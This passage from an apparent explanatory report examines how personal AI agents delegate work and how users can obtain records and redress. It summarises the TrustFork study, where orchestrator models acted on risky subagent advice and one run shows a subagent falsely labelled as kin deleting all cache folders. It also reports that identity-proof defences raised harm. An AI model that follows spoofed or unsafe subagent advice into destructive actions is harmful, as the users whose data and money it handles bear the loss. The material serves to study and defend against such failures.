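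The researchers combined eight models with three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi) to make 16 systems, and collected 27,826 valid runs. They also changed the labels the orchestrator saw, which described the model each subagent used, how powerful it was, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space. An installed cleaning program would delete every cache folder if run. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as belonging to its own family, and the subagent ran the program. Another subagent checked the work only after the files were gone.

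When another subagent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average. The figure ranged from 48.0% to 100% and exceeded 50% in 14 of the 16 systems. It covers only runs with a contradiction, and most runs had none. In 760 runs, the risky subagent kept its influence despite a contradiction.

Asking more subagents helped less than might be expected. In the eight OpenCode systems, when all four subagents had replied and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Some of the extra replies supported the risky advice. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice less often when they consulted all four (33.5%, down from 63.8%), but the share of tasks in which the risk spread was only five percentage points lower.

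Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. The risk spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response after 24.0% of warnings from the same model family, compared with 3.3% of warnings from a different family.

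Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with the same orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. The table gives the score for harm at the end of the run, where lower is better.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the subagents' identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the identities are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

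Hiding identities was the most consistent defence. It improved 20 of 24 results across eight measures of safety and usefulness, although final harm fell only in OpenClaw. Proof of identity increased final harm in all three programs, probably because it made a misleading signal more convincing. A compulsory check improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, which often failed to pass the safer responses back to the orchestrator. In OpenCode, the check also raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

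### Applying TrustFork to outside services

TrustFork tests subagents that work on files in a shared workspace. Its percentages don't apply to an outside service that returns a lease review, because that service has no access to the workspace and nobody expects one in four services to be hostile. But a personal agent uses the same kind of model to compare conflicting replies, so it may well give too much weight to a famous name and too little to a warning.

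The agent has to check each service's identity to keep impostors out. Ordinary software can do this first and then remove the names before a model compares the answers, just as it shuffles offers so that the first one has no advantage. The software should also confirm that every reply has reached the model, since a warning that doesn't reach the model can't affect the comparison.

Software should also enforce the response to a contradiction. Suppose one review concludes that the lease allows subletting and another finds a clause that forbids it. The agent can find the clause in the lease, show the user both readings, and ask the tenants' association if the wording is unclear. It shouldn't let its model pick the more convincing review. The agent doesn't sign the lease or pay the removal firm's deposit until someone has settled the question.

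## Keeping records and getting redress

Some failures will get past every check, and the user then has to show what happened and find a company that is obliged to put it right. The agent has to collect the evidence during the work, because a service that has lost a client's money has little reason to supply it afterwards.

### What to record at each hand-over

Srinivasan (2026) writes on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site that most exchanges between agents leave no log, so a person harmed by a chain of services can hardly prove which one caused the harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the caller's identity, the task, the token used, the time and the outcome of every A2A interaction. Each entry also names the task that led to it, so an investigator can work out the order of the chain. The agent should record more than this for a consumer dispute.

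| Record | Entry for the deposit | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Book one removal on 14 March with the firm the user picked | Whether the service did the job it accepted |
| Data sent | Name, date, offer number, postcodes | What the service could have leaked |
| Authority given | One payment of 900 euros to the booking service, today only | Whether a charge exceeded the permission |
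| Reply | The full confirmation, with any signature | What the service promised |
| Checks made | The firm's answer when the agent asked about the booking | What the agent knew, and when |
| User's approvals | The exact question and the user's answer | Whether the user agreed to this payee and amount |

The agent should also note the service's legal name and address, which the user will need for a formal claim.

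*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. These logs can help an engineer find a fault, but they are weaker evidence of why the agent acted. Research cited by Cheong and colleagues has shown that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

A complete log is itself a collection of private data. The agent can keep the documents in an archive on the user's device and put only their hashes in the log. The log of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) stores hashes in this way and links its entries:

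hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the one before it, and H is the hash function. If someone edits an old entry or deletes one from the middle, the later hashes no longer match. But the hashes still match if someone deletes the newest entries, or if whoever holds the signing key rebuilds the whole log. The agent's company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this, so that a neutral party can settle a dispute between two organisations without trusting either.

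In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the receiving service signs a receipt for each request. The user can fetch the receipts even after an attacker has taken over the agent, and the agent can't forge them. But a dishonest service can refuse to issue receipts.

### Signed delegation records

A receipt covers one hand-over. For longer chains, *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes records designed to show, after an incident, which company released a particular text and whether the company before it in the chain approved the hand-over.

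Suppose the booking service passes a job to a second service. In the strongest version of the design, the record takes shape like this:

1. The second service's agent produces a reply. Ordinary software calculates the reply's hash and puts it in a record with the company's name, an expiry time, a one-time number and the record's position in the chain. The language model never holds the signing key or fills in these fields.
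2. Both companies sign a statement that combines the hash of the booking service's own record with the contents of the new one. The booking service's signature shows that it authorised the hand-over, and the second service's signature shows that it accepted.
3. The second service signs the completed record.
4. A verifier receives the whole chain, looks up each company's public key in a registry, checks the signatures and expiry times, and recalculates the hashes.

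If someone removes a record from the middle, the next record refers to a missing hash. If someone shortens the chain, the number of records doesn't match the position that the last company signed. A verifier that remembers earlier one-time numbers can reject an old record if someone presents it again.

The double signature protects against a thief who steals the second service's key. In a simpler design, only the second service signs the link, so the thief could attach a fraudulent job to any booking service whose records are visible. When both signatures are required, the verifier would reject that link because the booking service's signature would be missing. A thief with both keys could still forge the link. The drawback is that the booking service has to be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it refuses.

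The verifier has to trust the software that signs each reply, the secrecy of the keys, its own program, and whoever admits companies to the registry. Liu and Yu acknowledge that the design doesn't protect an open market where fraudsters can register themselves. Personal agents meet unfamiliar services in that kind of market.

A signature also doesn't make the content true. The second service can sign "deposit forwarded" while keeping the money, and the record will prove only that it made that statement. The design doesn't force a company to disclose a hand-over, either. The booking service could hire the second service privately and sign the reply as its own, although it would then be the only company on record as making the promise.

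Liu and Yu tested their program with 27,000 tampered chains, and it accepted none of them. They treat this as a check on the program, not a measure of security, because they chose the types of tampering themselves. In a live test with A2A, MCP and a small language model, all 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification. A task took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without records, so the added delay is no obstacle to using them. When the researchers simulated a stolen key, the simpler design accepted the false link, but the double signature exposed it. The "companies" in this test were separate programs on one computer, so the result provides little evidence about firms with a reason to obstruct each other.

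### The lost deposit

Suppose the user approves the 900 euro deposit, and the agent pays the booking service with a single-use card number. The booking service passes the job and the money to a second service, which is supposed to pay the removal firm. The agent checks with the firm, which confirms that it is holding the date. But the deposit never arrives, the firm gives the date to another customer, and no van comes. The second service has stopped replying.

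| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user approve the payment? | The agent's log | Yes, 900 euros to the booking service |
| Did the booking service receive it? | The card statement | Yes |
| Did it pass the job on? | The record that both services signed | Yes |
| What did the second service report? | Its signed reply | That it had forwarded the deposit |
| Did the removal firm get the money? | The firm's word | The firm denies it |
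| Where is the money? | The second service's bank statements | Unknown, because the user can't see them |

The records trace the payment only as far as the second service's bank account. They can't show whether the money was stolen, an account number was mistyped, or the removal firm received the money and is lying. A court or the police could obtain the bank statements, but the agent can't.

That gap may not matter much for the user's own claim, because the card statement and the confirmation already show that the booking service took 900 euros and didn't provide the removal. The signed chain is more useful to the booking service, which needs it to pursue the second service. The chain would matter more to the user after a data leak, when no payment shows which companies had the lease.

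### Who answers for the second service

US common law covers this kind of chain when it is between people or companies. Section 3.15 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the law that courts often follow, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the booking service was acting as the user's agent, it is therefore responsible to the user for the second service's conduct.

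If the booking service replies that it works for the removal firm, the user may have a claim against the firm. The Restatement recognises "apparent authority" when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal because of what the principal has said or done. A firm that tells customers to book only through one service has given them good reason to believe that they can pay the firm through that service. These are US rules. A European court would apply national law but would need much the same records.

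The personal agent is not a party in this legal chain, because agency under the Restatement is a relationship between persons who both consent to it. Software can't consent, and as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes, it can't pay damages or appear in court. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. They also doubt that common law would make the company behind a personal agent the user's legal agent, because that would require the user to control its actions directly.

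The user's claim against that company therefore depends largely on the contract and on consumer law. Software terms commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy, exclude indirect losses and cap compensation, often at what the customer has paid. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that in automated share trading, every provider agrees that the user bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake. EU law limits such exclusions, since unfair terms in a consumer contract don't bind the consumer.

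Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that right now "nobody has to" repay a user whose agent loses 10,000 dollars. That claim is too broad for the deposit, because the booking service took the money in return for a promise. It is closer to true when the user's own agent makes the mistake and the terms exclude liability.

### Statutes and cases

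Blaming the software is becoming a poor defence. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot alone was responsible for bad advice it had given a customer, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision doesn't bind US courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute.

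Neither settles how to divide responsibility along a chain. Srinivasan observes that when three companies' agents interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. Legislators could make each company liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would suit users, who can usually identify the company behind their own agent. It would also give that company a reason to use only large, approved partners, which would disadvantage small honest services.

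The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), it would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and require consumer agents to act in their users' best interests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that users couldn't waive these duties, and that agents would have to keep auditable records in real time. But the bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or is manipulated by a prompt injection. It is still before a Senate committee.

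The EU has no liability law specifically for AI agents, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. Srinivasan argues that the Act is poorly suited to chains of agents, because a company may not know which other agents its own agent has called.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes liability for defects without proof of fault, and Cheong and colleagues highlight its presumptions in favour of claimants who can't see the evidence. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as the deposit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better route for a leaked lease, because it entitles people to compensation for harm from unlawful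 handling of their data.

### The case for a duty of loyalty

These laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened. The duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents would apply from the start. It would have four parts:

- Disclose commissions and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners at the users' expense.
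- Use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would apply only while an agent acts with a user's authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues would introduce it first in fields such as health and finance, where companies already balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders. They argue that Congress has to create the duty because courts probably won't do so through common law.

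A duty like this need not ban commissions. The Restatement forbids an agent to take benefits from third parties in connection with its work unless the principal consents after learning the material facts. Under a statute modelled on that rule, a company like Instinct could still take a share of a merchant's sale if it told the user about the arrangement and the user agreed. A vague clause in its terms of service would probably not be enough.

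Cheong and colleagues doubt that loyalty can work when a trainer, a host and a developer all shape an agent's behaviour. They add that complete loyalty to one user could be dangerous if the agent ignored safety rules in order to obey. Genasci Smith and colleagues partly answer this objection by placing the duty of loyalty on companies and limiting it to the delegated task. It would still be hard to prove which company had caused a disloyal recommendation.

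Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software. They would instead use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent through training and through the interfaces that control what an agent can do. They agree with Genasci Smith and colleagues that developers have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and disagree mainly about how to fix this. Training alone seems unlikely to be enough when the company doing the training profits from the conflict of interest.

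Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. A user can't see the cheaper hotel that an agent left out, and the loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede this and propose that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and penalties may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push companies from advertising towards subscriptions, which would remove a conflict of interest but could make free-to-use agents scarcer.

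Even a well-enforced duty would not clearly cover every service used in the house move. It would bind the company behind the personal agent, and perhaps the booking service while it handles the user's money. It may not bind a comparison site that only returns a list, because that site may not be acting with the user's authority.

### Getting the money back

| Remedy | Effect on the 900 euro loss | Against an anonymous or foreign operator |
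|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Returns any money not yet released | Works if the escrow company is honest |
| Chargeback | Can reverse a card payment for a service that never came | Often works, because the claim goes through the merchant's bank |
| Insurance | Pays if the policy covers the loss | Can work without finding the culprit |
| Revoking a token | Stops further payments only | Works, because the bank or other issuer enforces it |
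| Reporting the service | Warns others and may start an investigation | Weak, since the operator can return under a new name |
| Lawsuit | Can force a refund | Useless without a name; slow and costly abroad |

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the parties meet an agreed condition, such as the arrival of the van. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that uses escrow for service fees. The parties first sign an agreement setting out the acceptance test, deadlines and dispute procedure. Escrow fits a lease review well, though someone still has to judge whether the review was good enough.

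Hua and colleagues point out that escrow alone isn't enough when a service needs the client's money before it can do the job. If the removal firm needs 200 euros in advance to hire a van, that money has to leave escrow early, but the other 700 can stay there until moving day, which limits the possible loss to 200. For the money released early, the standard adds an underwriter, who charges a premium, may demand collateral from the service, and repays the user if the job fails in a way the agreement covers. With a 2% risk of losing 900 euros, the expected loss is 18 euros, so an underwriter who adds 50% for costs and profit would charge 27 euros. The agent should find the escrow company itself, because fraudsters run fake ones.

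A chargeback is the most practical remedy for the lost deposit, since the user paid by card. The card issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant here is the booking service, so it doesn't matter that the second service has disappeared. The user should claim that they never received what they paid for, not that the payment was unauthorised, because they approved it.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, and that the bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The agent's log or a signed payment mandate can supply that information. Card networks set deadlines for claims, so the agent should start one promptly. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments offer no comparable right to dispute a payment.

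Insurance is less developed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for insurers, find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older business policies that neither mention nor exclude it, and that insurers have begun to add exclusions. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could trigger many claims at once. The paper is about cover for companies, but a user benefits indirectly if the booking service has such a policy, because the service is then more likely to be able to pay.

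As soon as something goes wrong, the agent should revoke any permission that is still active. It should tell the bank and the removal firm about this as well as the booking service, because under the Restatement, outsiders may keep relying on someone's apparent authority as long as they reasonably believe in it. It can then report the failure to the registry that listed the service and to the company that pools its users' records. If the booking service is in another EU country, the user can also use the European Small Claims Procedure for claims of up to 5,000 euros, but needs the company's name and address.

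None of these remedies can undo a data leak. Revoking a token stops a service from fetching more documents but doesn't erase the copies it already has. Under the GDPR, the user can ask each company in the chain to delete the lease, and the delegation records help identify those companies. But an anonymous operator can ignore the request, and even an honest company can't retrieve copies that a thief has already sold. The landlord can open a new bank account, and a court may award the user compensation, but if the lease included the stairlift clause, the people who read it will still know that the tenant's mother is disabled.
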